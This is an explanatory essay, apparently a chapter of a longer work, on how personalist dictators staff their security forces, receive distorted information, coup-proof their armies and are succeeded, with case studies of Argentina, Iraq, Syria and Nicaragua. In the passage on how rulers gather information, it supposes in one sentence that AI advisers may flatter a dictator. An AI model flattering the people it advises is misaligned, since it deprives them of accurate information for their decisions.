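Argentina's last dictatorship offers one of the best tests of who does a regime's most sensitive work. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel traced all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served between 1975 and 1983 in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the regime's kidnappings and murders. Scharpf and Gläßel ranked each officer within his graduating class from 0 (best) to 100 (worst) and estimated how rank affected his chance of joining the battalion, allowing for age, branch of the army, literacy in his home province and training.

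An average infantry officer had a 2.5 percent chance of joining the secret police if he graduated at the top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he graduated at the bottom. Low-ranked graduates had little hope of promotion and risked forced retirement, and secret police work offered them another way to advance. Class rank is still a weak predictor of whether any one man joined, since about 91 percent of those at the bottom never did.

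The finding only partly supports Egorov and Sonin. It mainly shows that weaker officers wanted the work, and the army may have accepted them because better officers did not apply. Argentina was also ruled by a junta, so the study can't show whether a personalist ruler would choose differently.

Weak officers can also threaten a dictator. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) describes a book in which Scharpf and Gläßel extend the research to 15,000 Argentine officers. They found that men with stalled careers tended either to join repressive units or to take part in coups, hoping to do better under a new leader. A dictator who fills his army with disappointed men may therefore make a coup more likely.

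How rulers weigh loyalty against competence also depends on the threat they face. Daniel Mattingly studied more than 10,000 appointments in China's army and found that its leaders usually tried to balance personal ties with professional experience. They promoted more officers with ties to top leaders when they faced serious domestic threats, and officers with combat experience when they faced foreign ones. Jetter and Swasito (2024) reproduced all the main results in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*. They used Mattingly's own database, so their work confirms his calculations but not his way of measuring loyalty. Nikookalamyaghoubi (2025), in *The Autocrat's Dilemma*, likewise finds that autocrats prefer technically competent ministers when the threat comes from abroad.

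Saddam's choices follow this pattern up to a point. During the war with Iran, when Iraq was in danger of defeat, he built the Republican Guard into a force with a regional reputation for competence. After the uprisings of 1991, he told his armed forces that their first task was to protect the regime, their second to prepare for threats from the region, and their third to resist another American-led attack. In 2002 and 2003 the foreign threat grew again, but he still thought a revolt was more likely than an invasion, so he didn't give able officers more freedom. A ruler chooses competence only if he recognizes the foreign threat, and bad information can keep him from recognizing it.

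Some rulers manage to keep able officers loyal. Scharpf (2024), in *The authoritarian security apparatus*, argues that they can do this through command posts, because ambitious officers need command experience to advance. Mexico's ruling party did something similar with its politicians.

### Praise that nobody has to believe

Saddam had ancient Babylon rebuilt over its ruins, with his initials on the bricks. In October 2002 his government announced that all 11.4 million eligible voters had taken part in a referendum on his presidency and that all of them had voted yes. Few people can have believed this, but officials still had good reason to repeat it.

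Extravagant praise can serve as a costly signal, an act that is informative because a disloyal person would find it more expensive. Suppose that praising the leader brings a promotion worth 5. A loyal official loses 2 through embarrassment. An official who hopes to join the opposition one day loses 8, because its members will remember what he said. Only the loyal man flatters, so the leader learns something. If the leader now also punishes silence, and the punishment costs 10, flattery is worth 15 to both men and both flatter. Praise twice as extravagant, costing 4 and 16, would separate them again, but only until the leader raised the punishment for leaving it out. (These numbers are invented too.)

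Officials competing for favour make flattery more extravagant in the same way. Once one minister has called the leader a genius, a colleague who merely calls him wise may look disloyal. This can happen without pressure from the leader. In the 1930s, Soviet towns asked to be renamed after senior politicians, partly in the hope of gaining a patron in Moscow, and the politicians often refused.

*Playing the Sycophant Card* (Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup, 2025) found that officials who flattered Vladimir Putin were rewarded. Yet many Russian officials don't flatter him. *Putin's 'yes men'*, an article about the research, suggests that people differ in how uncomfortable they are with lying, and that everyone becomes a flatterer only under extreme repression such as Stalin's terror of 1937–38. If so, Putin can still learn something about people from their praise. Saddam could learn much less, because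 omitting praise in his Iraq could be dangerous.

Praise also took the place of information. A defence minister's report on a large exercise called Golden Falcon, held shortly before the 2003 invasion, consisted mostly of tributes to Saddam and curses on his enemies. American researchers found no sign that the two army corps named in the report had carried out any significant manoeuvres. On March 9, 2003, one unit received a "movement order" full of promises of victory but with no usable instructions.

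Six months after the referendum, most of the militia had gone home before American tanks reached them. This shows that Iraqis' public enthusiasm gave Saddam little information about what they would do in a war. It is weak evidence about what they had believed, because sincere supporters may also flee from tanks.

### Personal rule and war

If personalist rulers hear less bad news and have fewer colleagues to restrain them, they should start more wars. The political scientist Jessica Weeks tested this in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), which Blattman and colleagues cite as the main evidence. She sorted dictatorships by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or officers, and compared how often each type started military disputes with other states. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more aggressive than democracies. Personalist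 regimes were more aggressive, but so were juntas.

The result for juntas means that collective rule does not by itself keep a country at peace. Weeks argues that civilian insiders tend to be more sceptical of force than officers. For personalist regimes, she stresses that nobody can punish the leader for a reckless war, and that men who reach power violently are more willing to use violence abroad. Bad information may also be a cause, but her comparison can't separate its effect from those two. The disputes she counted also include threats and border clashes, most of which never become wars.

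When Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nobody in Russia was well placed to punish him for a reckless war, and he may also have been badly informed. At a televised meeting three days before the invasion, he asked his Security Council whether Russia should recognize two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving Western governments a last chance to negotiate. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions, which nobody had proposed. The army then tried to seize Kyiv quickly, failed, and withdrew from northern Ukraine within six weeks.

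In March 2022 US officials said that Putin's advisers had been too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. The officials may have been right, but they were Russia's adversaries, and there is no captured archive to check their claim against. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* compares Putin's decision to invade with Saddam's attack on Kuwait. In a later essay, *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Sonin (2024) argues that authoritarian rule does not fully explain the invasion, because it would not have happened without Russia's imperial tradition. Better advice might have changed Putin's estimate of Russia's likely losses, but not his belief that Ukraine belonged with Russia.

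American officials also underestimated Ukraine's military. They correctly predicted the invasion, but many expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had little reason to fear their president, so fear can't be the only reason Putin underestimated Ukraine.

### What Saddam knew, and what democracies got wrong

Saddam did hear some bad news. In October 1994, when Qusay announced that his father had decided to invade Kuwait again, several division commanders warned that their troops could not fight the Americans. Saddam considered jailing the most outspoken of them but instead told him to read less. He pulled his forces back after the United States sent tens of thousands of troops to Kuwait. The optimistic forecasts of the 1990s evidently did not convince him. In 2003 he kept his air force out of the war because, according to its commander, he considered it worse than useless against American aircraft.

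Saddam could also be deterred. According to a briefing published by the Washington Institute, Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, told him in January 1991 that all his chemical and biological weapons were ready for use. Saddam did not use them against the American-led coalition, and the researchers at the briefing concluded that deterrence had worked. A ruler with a distorted picture of the world may therefore still respond to a clear enough threat.

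Rulers also try to get information without relying on frightened subordinates. Saddam had several security agencies that reported on one another, as the Assads did in Syria. But Iraq's secret police punished people for visiting the wrong websites, so most officials with internet access refused to use it. A ruler can instead collect data on what people do, as Xi Jinping's government does with AI surveillance. He can also consult AI advisers, though they may flatter him too.

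Democratic leaders also misjudge wars, as they did in Iraq in 2003. The American and British governments justified the war by claiming that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, which did not exist, and they badly underestimated how hard it would be to govern the country afterwards. Advisers in a democracy can also be reluctant to contradict a president who has made up his mind, even though they risk only their careers.

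The two sides differed more in how they examined their mistakes. In 2005 a US presidential commission reported publicly that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. The report came too late to affect the 2004 presidential election, which George W. Bush won. Saddam also ordered studies of his 1991 defeat, but his officers had to assume that invading Kuwait had been sound. At one review, the commander of the Republican Guard boasted that his men had spread out to protect themselves from American nuclear missiles. The United States had not deployed the missiles he named, and spreading out had made his units easier targets for American tanks.

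## Syria under the Assads: divided security forces, family succession and sudden collapse

Hafez al-Assad, like Saddam, rose through the Ba'ath Party, though the Syrian and Iraqi branches were bitter enemies. He was defence minister when he seized power in Syria in November 1970. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949, though other lists have fewer. No further coup succeeded under the Assads. Hafez ruled until he died in 2000, and his son Bashar then held power until December 2024, when his army dissolved in less than two weeks.

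### Relatives, Alawites and rival forces

The French colonial administration recruited Syria's officers mainly from minorities, and after independence ethnic and religious groups pushed one another out of the army. Kurdish officers lost their positions after a coup in 1954, Sunni Arabs after the Ba'ath took power in 1963, and Druze after a failed coup of their own. By 1970 Assad and his fellow Alawites, who follow an offshoot of Shia Islam and made up about 12 percent of the population, held almost all the important commands.

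There were too few Alawites to fill Assad's army. Quinlivan calculates that Alawites were 12 percent of Syrians and that men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population, so a force of every Alawite man that age would have had 13.7 members per 1,000 Syrians, or 18.4 with men in their forties. Keeping order in Northern Ireland took about 20 per 1,000 residents. Assad therefore conscripted Sunnis for the ranks and put Alawites in the posts from which an officer could start or stop a coup. He also gave prominent offices to Sunni allies, such as Mustafa Tlass, his defence minister for 28 years.

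Several separate forces were stationed around Damascus. Assad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which began as guards for airfields and government buildings and had grown to four brigades by 1982. Ali Haydar, another trusted Alawite, ran the Special Forces. The Republican Guard and the army's 3rd Armoured Division were also close to the capital. At least four intelligence agencies watched the army, the public and one another. Only three or four security chiefs were allowed to telephone the president.

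### How each device stops a coup

Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces so that no group of officers can seize power. Plotters usually need a few units near the capital, and they need the rest of the state to accept the coup quickly. A ruler can make those units harder to recruit by giving command of them to relatives or members of his own group, who expect to lose their positions if he falls. He can make quick acceptance less likely by building a second army outside the defence ministry's control. This army needs to fight near the palace only long enough that other officers can't assume the coup has succeeded, so it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war against the regular army.

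Rival intelligence agencies protect the ruler from his own spies. Iraq had a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, and in June 1973 he nearly overthrew the government. Competition for the ruler's favour also keeps the agencies active, and a regime can fall if its police stay at home.

Quinlivan adds that professional training can make coups less likely. A well-trained officer wants more troops before he attacks the palace guard, so he has to recruit more people. If each plotter has a 5 percent chance of revealing the plot (an invented figure), a plot of 10 people stays secret 60 percent of the time and a plot of 40 stays secret 13 percent of the time.

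All of this is expensive. Iraq and Saudi Arabia paid for it with oil. Syria had less oil, so Assad let his supporters profit from import licences and his security officials from smuggling across the Lebanese border.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) gives the example of Iraq's royal family. In July 1958 the government mobilized troops to support the king of Jordan, who feared a revolt. The troops marched on Baghdad instead, and the royal family died in the coup.

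In the invented example below, a ruler survives only if his guard defeats a rebellion and doesn't then overthrow him.

| Size of guard | Chance that it defeats a rebellion | Chance that it overthrows the ruler | Chance that he survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| Medium | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The ruler is safest with the medium guard, even though it has a 30 percent chance of losing to the rebels. But he could appoint officers who would lose everything if he fell. If this reduced the risk of a coup to 2, 8 and 20 percent for the small, medium and large guards, his chances of survival would become 39, 64 and 72 percent, and the large guard would be the safest. A dictator whose officers depend on him can therefore keep a much more powerful force.

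Assad's brother Rifaat showed that such loyalty has limits. When Assad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat, whose Defense Companies were the largest force in Damascus, meant to replace him. Assad brought in Haydar's Special Forces and parts of the 3rd Armoured Division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The standoff began in late February 1984, and on March 30 Rifaat ordered his troops into the city. The sheikhs of one Alawite sect reportedly told their followers to quit the Defense Companies. Rifaat backed down after a meeting with his brother, who sent him abroad in May and reduced the Defense Companies to an ordinary army division. Assad's other forces had stopped a threat that Assad himself had created by giving Rifaat four brigades.

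McMahon and Slantchev argue that the guardianship dilemma is less severe than it seems. Guards who overthrow a ruler during a war have to fight the same enemy afterwards. A more dangerous enemy makes power less attractive to them, so they should be more loyal when the ruler needs them most. The two crises in Syria fit this argument. By 1984 the army had crushed an Islamist uprising, so a new president would have had no rebels to fight. After 2011 any officer who removed Bashar al-Assad would have inherited a civil war.

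### Coups prevented, and the price in war

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) studies counterbalancing, the use of other security forces to offset the army. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, an interview about De Bruin's later book, her data cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. De Bruin also examined sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of which failed, and concluded that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters in different forces to coordinate.

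But counterbalancing does not seem to deter officers from attempting coups. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that coup attempts become more common when rulers create new counterweights. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says the new forces can provoke attempts. The link may also exist partly because a ruler who senses a plot has good reason to create a new guard.

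*The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and is more sceptical. Coups became rarer, but long-serving rulers still ran a high risk of being overthrown in one. Even a risk of 2 percent a year adds up to 45 percent over thirty years. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) also point out that senior commanders and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so a measure that works against one group may not work against the other.

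Coup-proofing hurt Syria's military performance in the war of October 1973. Shortly before the war, the Soviet Union supplied Egypt and Syria with several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its T-62s to brigades that led the fighting in the Sinai, but Syria gave its own to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions in reserve. Three Syrian infantry divisions made the first assault on Israel with older equipment. The guard lost many of its new tanks on the third day, when two of its battalions attacked on their own. Quinlivan's comparison is good because the two armies received the same tanks and fought the same enemy at the same time, though on different terrain.

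Coup-proofing can also make rebellion more likely. In *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. He argues that this danger is greatest when the risk of a coup is high, because the ruler then hesitates to send his best units away from the capital.

### Personal control and violence against civilians

Sheena Greitens, who compared the secret police of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, argues that the arrangements that prevent coups also make repression more violent. Rival agencies hide information from one another, and agencies staffed from one social group have few informants in the others. They can't tell who is organizing the opposition, so they punish whole neighbourhoods. In February 1982 the Defense Companies and other units crushed the Islamist uprising in Hama by shelling and razing whole districts.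 Estimates of the dead range from about 10,000 to 40,000.

Personal rule appears to have a similar effect across countries. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used data on degrees of personal rule and found that repression increases as a dictator gains personal power.

Chin and his co-authors scored dictators from 1946 to 2010 only on their control of the army and police, using five signs similar to the military ones in the yearly index. Large nonviolent protest campaigns began in only 3.8 percent of the years in their data. When a dictator's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the chance of a campaign fell by about 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. People seem to protest less when they expect soldiers to obey an order to shoot.

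The study then compared repression in the first year of 181 campaigns, across 111 regimes, with its level in the three years before. Repression was higher where the ruler had more personal control over the security forces. The difference was large in the first year and had roughly disappeared by the fifth. Accounting for past repression makes it less likely that the difference only reflects governments that were already brutal, but it can't rule out that some dictators tightened their control because they saw protests coming.

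Greater personal control also lowered the yearly chance of a transition to democracy by a little over 2 percentage points. The average chance was only about 2 percent, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that Alexander Grundholm reached a nearly opposite conclusion in 2020, finding that protests are more likely to bring down personalist dictators than other dictators. Both could be partly right if strong personal control deters all but the most determined protest movements.

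### Why the elite accepted Bashar

Hafez al-Assad had prepared his eldest son, Bassel, to succeed him, but Bassel died in a car crash in 1994. Bashar, then 28, was training as an eye doctor in London. His father called him home, sent him to a military academy and promoted him quickly, while removing men who might oppose Bashar's succession. Haydar, who had helped save the president in 1984, lost his command in 1994. When Hafez died on June 10, 2000, parliament lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, Bashar's age. The Ba'ath Party nominated him a week later.

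It is not obvious why the generals and party leaders accepted Bashar, who had far less experience than they did. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that hereditary succession benefits both the ruler and the elite. A powerful colleague named as heir has a reason to remove the ruler early, whereas a son is usually young enough to wait. A son is also an obvious choice, so the elite can agree on him without fighting one another.

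Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six barons each hold a post worth 40 and that the presidency is worth 100. If they contest the presidency, each has one chance in six of winning, and a loser has an even chance of keeping his post. A contest is then worth about 33 to each baron, so they prefer to accept the son and keep their 40. If party rules let 90 percent of losers keep their posts, a contest is worth about 47 to each, and they prefer it to accepting the son.

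Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, collected data on 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War and found 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded. In seven of these, the ruler had come before his party. Five of those seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party had come before the ruler, and only three sons succeeded. Whether the ruler or the party came first correctly predicts 17 of the 22 outcomes, or 77 percent.

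Twenty-two cases is a small sample, and a ruler who creates his own party may also have other strengths that help his son succeed him. Syria doesn't fit the rule, because the Ba'ath had been in power for seven years before Assad took over. But it fits Tullock's reasoning, because the party had no experience of choosing a ruler peacefully. Coups had replaced its leaders in 1966 and 1970, and the older generals remembered what had happened to the losers. Salah Jadid, whom Assad overthrew in 1970, spent the rest of his life in prison.

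### Why the core of the army held in 2011

Protesters brought down Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in January 2011 and Hosni Mubarak of Egypt in February. In both countries, army commanders decided not to save the president. In *Endgames*, Bou Nassif links officers' choices that year to how their rulers had protected themselves from coups. Ben Ali had relied on the police and kept the army small and poor, so its officers lost little when he fled. Egypt's generals ran factories, farms and construction firms that they could expect to keep under another president. Many also disliked the idea of Mubarak's son Gamal, a former banker, succeeding him.

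Syrian officers had much more to lose. Chin and his co-authors cite Kheder Khaddour's research on middle-ranking officers who lived in military housing around Damascus, apart from most other Syrians. If they deserted, they would lose their homes, and they had few prospects outside the army. Alawite officers also feared revenge against their whole community. When protests spread in March 2011, many of them saw the demonstrators as a personal threat.

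Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, most of them Sunni conscripts, but they usually left alone or in small groups, and no division changed sides. Assad relied on units with mostly Alawite officers, especially the Republican Guard and the 4th Armoured Division, where his brother Maher was the dominant commander. He kept many less trusted troops in their barracks. Civil war followed, as it did in Libya when parts of the security forces defected and others stayed loyal.

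The loyal units could defend Damascus but not hold the country. The Lebanese militia Hezbollah and fighters organized by Iran reinforced them, and in September 2015 Russia began bombing the rebels. By 2020 Assad had recovered most of the large cities, and the war had killed around half a million people.

### Why it dissolved in 2024

On November 27, 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that governed much of Idlib province, launched an offensive towards Aleppo. They took the city within three days and Hama on December 5. On December 8 they entered Damascus, and Assad fled to Russia.

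Bashar al-Assad's soldiers had become very poor. The Syrian pound had fallen from about 50 to the dollar before the war to roughly 15,000, and an ordinary soldier's monthly pay was worth a few tens of dollars. Some men bribed their officers to let them stay at home, so units had fewer men than they did on paper. Others had served for years with no clear date of release. Tens of thousands of Alawites had died for the government, and it could no longer feed their families.

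Assad's allies were also weaker or busy elsewhere. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders that autumn, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Iran withdrew its officers from Syria as the rebels advanced. The army had depended on these officers to coordinate its units. Years of coup-proofing probably made their absence more damaging, because the units had separate chains of command and little practice helping one another.

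Poverty and missing allies explain why the army was weak, but not why it disappeared so quickly. Each soldier also had to guess what the others would do. Let w be what he gains by staying if the army holds, d what he loses by staying if it breaks, and h the chance, in his view, that it will hold. He stays if

h > d / (w + d).

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Gain if the army holds (w) | Loss if it breaks (d) | How sure he must be that it will hold |
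|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 90 | 60 | More than 40% |
| November 2024 | 20 | 60 | More than 75% |
| After a 50 percent pay rise | 30 | 60 | More than 67% |

Suppose that losing a city reduces soldiers' confidence from 90 to 70 percent. Using the 2011 numbers, they all stay, but using the November 2024 numbers, they all leave. The army then collapses because its soldiers expected it to. A ruler with machines instead of soldiers might avoid this danger. On December 4, Assad announced a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers. It might have helped a week earlier, but by the time he announced it, Aleppo had fallen, Hama was about to fall, and confidence had probably dropped too far.

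The rebels also made it safer for soldiers to surrender. HTS promised not to harm those who laid down their arms, and it tried to reassure religious minorities. In a 1999 discussion of Iraq, Quinlivan argued that offering such a regime's supporters survival would weaken their support more than threatening them with destruction. Assad gave his soldiers no reason to go on fighting. He left without a public statement and, by several accounts, without telling his brother Maher.

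### Who holds power in late 2026

In January 2025, a meeting of rebel commanders named Ahmed al-Sharaa, the leader of HTS, president. A temporary constitution issued that March gave him wide powers for a five-year transition. The same month, Assad loyalists attacked government forces on the coast, and pro-government fighters then killed many Alawite civilians. About 1,400 people died in the violence, which showed that the fears that had kept Alawite officers loyal in 2011 had some basis.

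A new parliament met for the first time on July 12, 2026. Regional electoral colleges had chosen two-thirds of its 210 members, and al-Sharaa had appointed the other 70 (Dalatey, 2026, *Syria's Sharaa appoints lawmakers, paving way for new parliament to convene*). On November 26, he appointed another member by decree (Abdulhameed, 2026, *President al-Sharaa appoints Ilham Hanan Ahmad to People's Assembly*). *New Syrian Parliament meets for first time in Damascus* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the parliament's powers as limited and reports that al-Sharaa supports general elections once the country has the infrastructure and documents to hold them.

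Zahran (2026), in *Komparse oder Mitspieler*, describes parliament's clashes with the government and its cautious attempts to go beyond a ceremonial role, but does not rate its chances of becoming independent very highly. The permanent constitution could change the balance of power. *Syria's path to permanent constitution* (2026), from the Kurdish news agency ANHA, reports criticism of the president's concentrated powers and says that neither the form of the new system nor the way of drafting the constitution has been settled.

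Violently removing one strongman often brings another to power, and Syria's formal institutions would do little to prevent it. For now, the armed factions may constrain al-Sharaa more than parliament does. The commanders who made him president brought their own fighters into the new army, and in 2025 many still led them. If these commanders can still act together, he is what Svolik would call a contested dictator. He could become an established one by replacing them with officers who owe their positions to him, as Hafez al-Assad did.

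## Nicaragua from Somoza to Ortega: why one strongman is often followed by another

The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua for more than forty years, until left-wing guerrillas called the Sandinistas overthrew it in July 1979. One of their leaders, Daniel Ortega, now rules the country with his wife, Rosario Murillo. In July 2026 he announced that there would be no more elections, according to ABC News' *Nicaragua’s Ortega moves to extend 20-year rule, says no elections anytime soon* (2026).

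Between Somoza's dictatorship and Ortega's personal rule, a group of nine Sandinista commanders governed Nicaragua, followed by almost seventeen years of elected governments after Ortega lost an election in 1990. An explanation of why strongmen recur there has to cover both the revolution that replaced one dictatorship with another and the later failure of a democracy.

### The Somozas and the revolution

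Anastasio Somoza García rose through the National Guard, a force the United States created while its marines occupied Nicaragua. He took command of it when the marines left in 1933, and three years later he forced out the elected president. He bargained with opponents who could not beat him. In 1950 he promised the opposition Conservatives a third of the seats in Congress, and in return they took part in an election he was certain to win.

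A young poet shot Somoza in 1956. Somoza's elder son, Luis, took over as president. The younger son, also called Anastasio, commanded the Guard and became president in 1967. Geddes and colleagues treat the whole period as one regime because the same family kept control.

The younger Anastasio lost much of his support after an earthquake destroyed the centre of Managua, the capital, in December 1972. He and his associates profited from relief money and rebuilding contracts, which angered business owners who had tolerated him. In January 1978 gunmen killed Pedro Joaquín Chamorro, the editor of the main opposition newspaper, and strikes and uprisings followed. Foreign mediators proposed a supervised vote on whether Somoza should stay, but he rejected their terms. He fled to Miami on July 17, 1979, after a war that had killed tens of thousands of people, and the Guard fell apart within two days.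 Assassins killed him in Paraguay the next year.

The Sandinistas built a new army and police force from their own fighters. Ortega headed the government and won a presidential election in 1984, but the nine commanders, three from each of the movement's factions, made the main decisions together. The Contras, rebels financed by the United States, fought the Sandinistas through most of the 1980s, and the economy collapsed. In February 1990 Ortega lost the presidency to Violeta Chamorro, the murdered editor's widow, with about 41 percent of the vote to her 55, and he accepted the result.

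### How Ortega came back and stayed

Ortega promised his supporters that he would "govern from below". Over the next few years many leading Sandinistas left the party after failing to reform it, and he kept control of what remained. He lost two more presidential elections, in 1996 and 2001.

Around 2000 Ortega made a pact with President Arnoldo Alemán, whose conservative party was his main opponent. Their two parties divided the seats on the Supreme Court and the electoral council. They also lowered the share of the vote that a candidate needed to win in the first round from 45 percent to 40, or to 35 with a lead of five points. In 2006 the conservatives split and Ortega won with 38 percent, a smaller share than he received when he lost in 1990.

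After Ortega took office in January 2007, Venezuela gave him cheap oil worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Much of the money from this oil went through a private company that his allies controlled, so the legislature had no say in how he spent it. Big business cooperated with him in return for influence over economic policy.

The constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row, or more than two in all. In 2009 Sandinista judges on the Supreme Court, meeting without their opposition colleagues, ruled that the ban did not apply to Ortega. His legislators removed the ban from the constitution in 2014, but by then it was little threat to him because he already controlled the people who could have enforced it.

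Many other presidents have done the same. Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules on terms or benefited from such a change. In 2025, six presidents cleared the way to stay in office longer, in El Salvador, Djibouti, Chad, Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire. Common methods include constitutional amendments, manipulated referendums and postponed elections.

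More than 85 percent of presidents trying to prolong their rule govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries it rates Partly Free. Democratic checks probably do tend to prevent presidents from evading term limits, but these figures overstate the effect, because a president who escapes a term limit usually also does things that lower his country's rating. Nicaragua still had competitive elections when Ortega won in 2006, but within three years its courts had failed as a check on him.

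In April 2018 a plan to raise social-security contributions and cut pensions set off protests across the country. Ortega withdrew the plan within days, but police and armed supporters had already killed dozens of people, and the protesters now wanted him to resign. The crackdown eventually killed hundreds. Before the 2021 election Ortega jailed every candidate who might have beaten him. In 2023 he sent more than 200 political prisoners to the United States and took away their citizenship.

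A new constitution in early 2025 made Murillo co-president, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and put the legislature, the courts and the electoral authority under the presidency's coordination. It also lets one co-president stay in office if the other dies. This gives Ortega a legal heir, and Meng found that having one makes a peaceful succession more likely.

Ortega may soon test that finding. On November 9, 2026, two days before he turned 81, he appeared in public for the first time in 68 days, his longest absence since 2007, and MercoPress' *Nicaragua* (2026) notes that the government has never reported on his health. He looked frail and confused, according to Teletica's *Reaparición de Ortega en Nicaragua tras dos meses de ausencia agita rumores* (2026). El Espectador's *Murillo ya prepara la sucesión de Ortega en Nicaraguga* (2026) reports that Murillo is already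 preparing to succeed him.

Murillo never commanded guerrillas, and some former guerrilla commanders have opposed her. Ortega's brother Humberto, who led the army until 1995, said in 2024 that nobody could hold the regime together after Daniel's death. Police confined him to his home, and he died that September. In 2025 they arrested Bayardo Arce, another of the nine commanders of the 1980s. Brownlee found that family succession usually failed where the party existed before the ruler gained power, as in Nicaragua. But he studied succession by sons, and Ortega has removed most of the party members who could have organized against his wife.

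### What usually follows a strongman

More than half of fallen autocracies give way to another autocracy. In Geddes and colleagues' data, personalist regimes were the least likely to lead to democracy, and military regimes were the only type that led to democracy more often than to a new dictatorship.

How a regime ends is strongly related to what comes next. Coups, uprisings, rebel armies or foreign invasions ended more than 80 percent of personalist regimes and more than 60 percent of party regimes, but fewer than half of military ones. Fewer than one in five of these forced collapses produced a democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the cases in which rulers lost an election or changed the rules themselves.

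Personalist rulers have good reason not to negotiate, since 69 percent faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party regimes. Their prospects also depend on who replaces them. The first two columns of figures below, from Geddes and colleagues, show how often a leader escaped all three.

| Type of regime | Leader unharmed if a new autocracy follows | Leader unharmed if democracy follows | Fighting on is safer if his chance of winning exceeds |
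|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 36% | 80% | 69% |
| Military | 37% | 63% | 41% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% | 24% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. Suppose a ruler cares only about his own safety. He can negotiate a move to democracy, or he can fight and stay safe in office if he wins. If he loses the fight, a new autocracy decides his fate. Let w be his chance of winning, a his chance of a good outcome under a new autocracy and d his chance under democracy. Fighting is safer when

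w + (1 − w)a > d, or w > (d − a) / (1 − a).

A party leader should therefore negotiate unless he is fairly confident of winning, while a personalist ruler should fight even if he thinks he has only a one-in-four chance. These figures are averages, and a particular ruler's odds may be better or worse. The calculation also treats exile as no better than death. Most dictators would prefer exile, which is why Geddes and colleagues suggest that a foreign government trying to end a personalist regime should offer its leader safe exile.

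They argue that personalist rulers are in danger even if a democracy replaces them, because they leave behind no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity. Nicaragua fits this argument well. Somoza's Guard could not survive without him, so no one in the country could have protected him if he had stepped down. In 1990 Ortega still had a disciplined party, and his brother remained head of the army for another five years. Many Sandinistas also kept houses and land they had taken from the state. Leaving office was therefore safe enough for Ortega to accept defeat, and he kept the means to return.

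Ortega now has much more to fear. The families of the people his forces killed in 2018 want justice, and he has driven almost all the opposition into exile. An analyst told ABC News that Ortega and Murillo evidently feared even the slightest political opening could threaten their hold on power.

### Emptied institutions, violent exits and lasting conditions

There are at least three possible reasons why democracy rarely follows personal rule. The ruler may have hollowed out the institutions that a democracy needs. His rule may end violently because he refuses to negotiate, and then whoever has the most guns takes over. Or the poverty and divisions that let him take power may still be there when he falls. Geddes and colleagues say their comparisons can't show which of these is responsible.

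Their figures still allow a rough check. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, who used the same data, found that around a third of personalist dictatorships became democracies. About two-thirds of those transitions to democracy were forced, and so were nearly all the transitions to a new autocracy. If "nearly all" means 95 percent, then 100 collapses of personalist regimes would divide like this:

| How the regime ended | Democracy followed | New autocracy followed | Share that became democracies |
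|---|---|---|---|
| By force | 22 | 64 | 26% |
| Without force | 11 | 3 | 79% |

Among dictatorships of every kind, under 20 percent become democracies after a forced collapse, compared with nearly 75 percent when the collapse isn't forced. So personalist regimes that fall by force seem no less likely to become democracies than other regimes that fall that way. Personalist regimes do worse overall because so many of them fall by force. The top row looks no worse than the average for all dictatorships, which suggests that emptied institutions don't do a great deal of extra damage after the collapse.

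The calculation combines rounded figures, and its bottom row is based on very few cases. The calculation also can't show that violence itself prevents democracy. A country where the ruler agrees to an election may already have a strong opposition and a cautious army, and so would have had better prospects however the ruler left. Emptied institutions may also have an effect earlier, by making a negotiated exit impossible.

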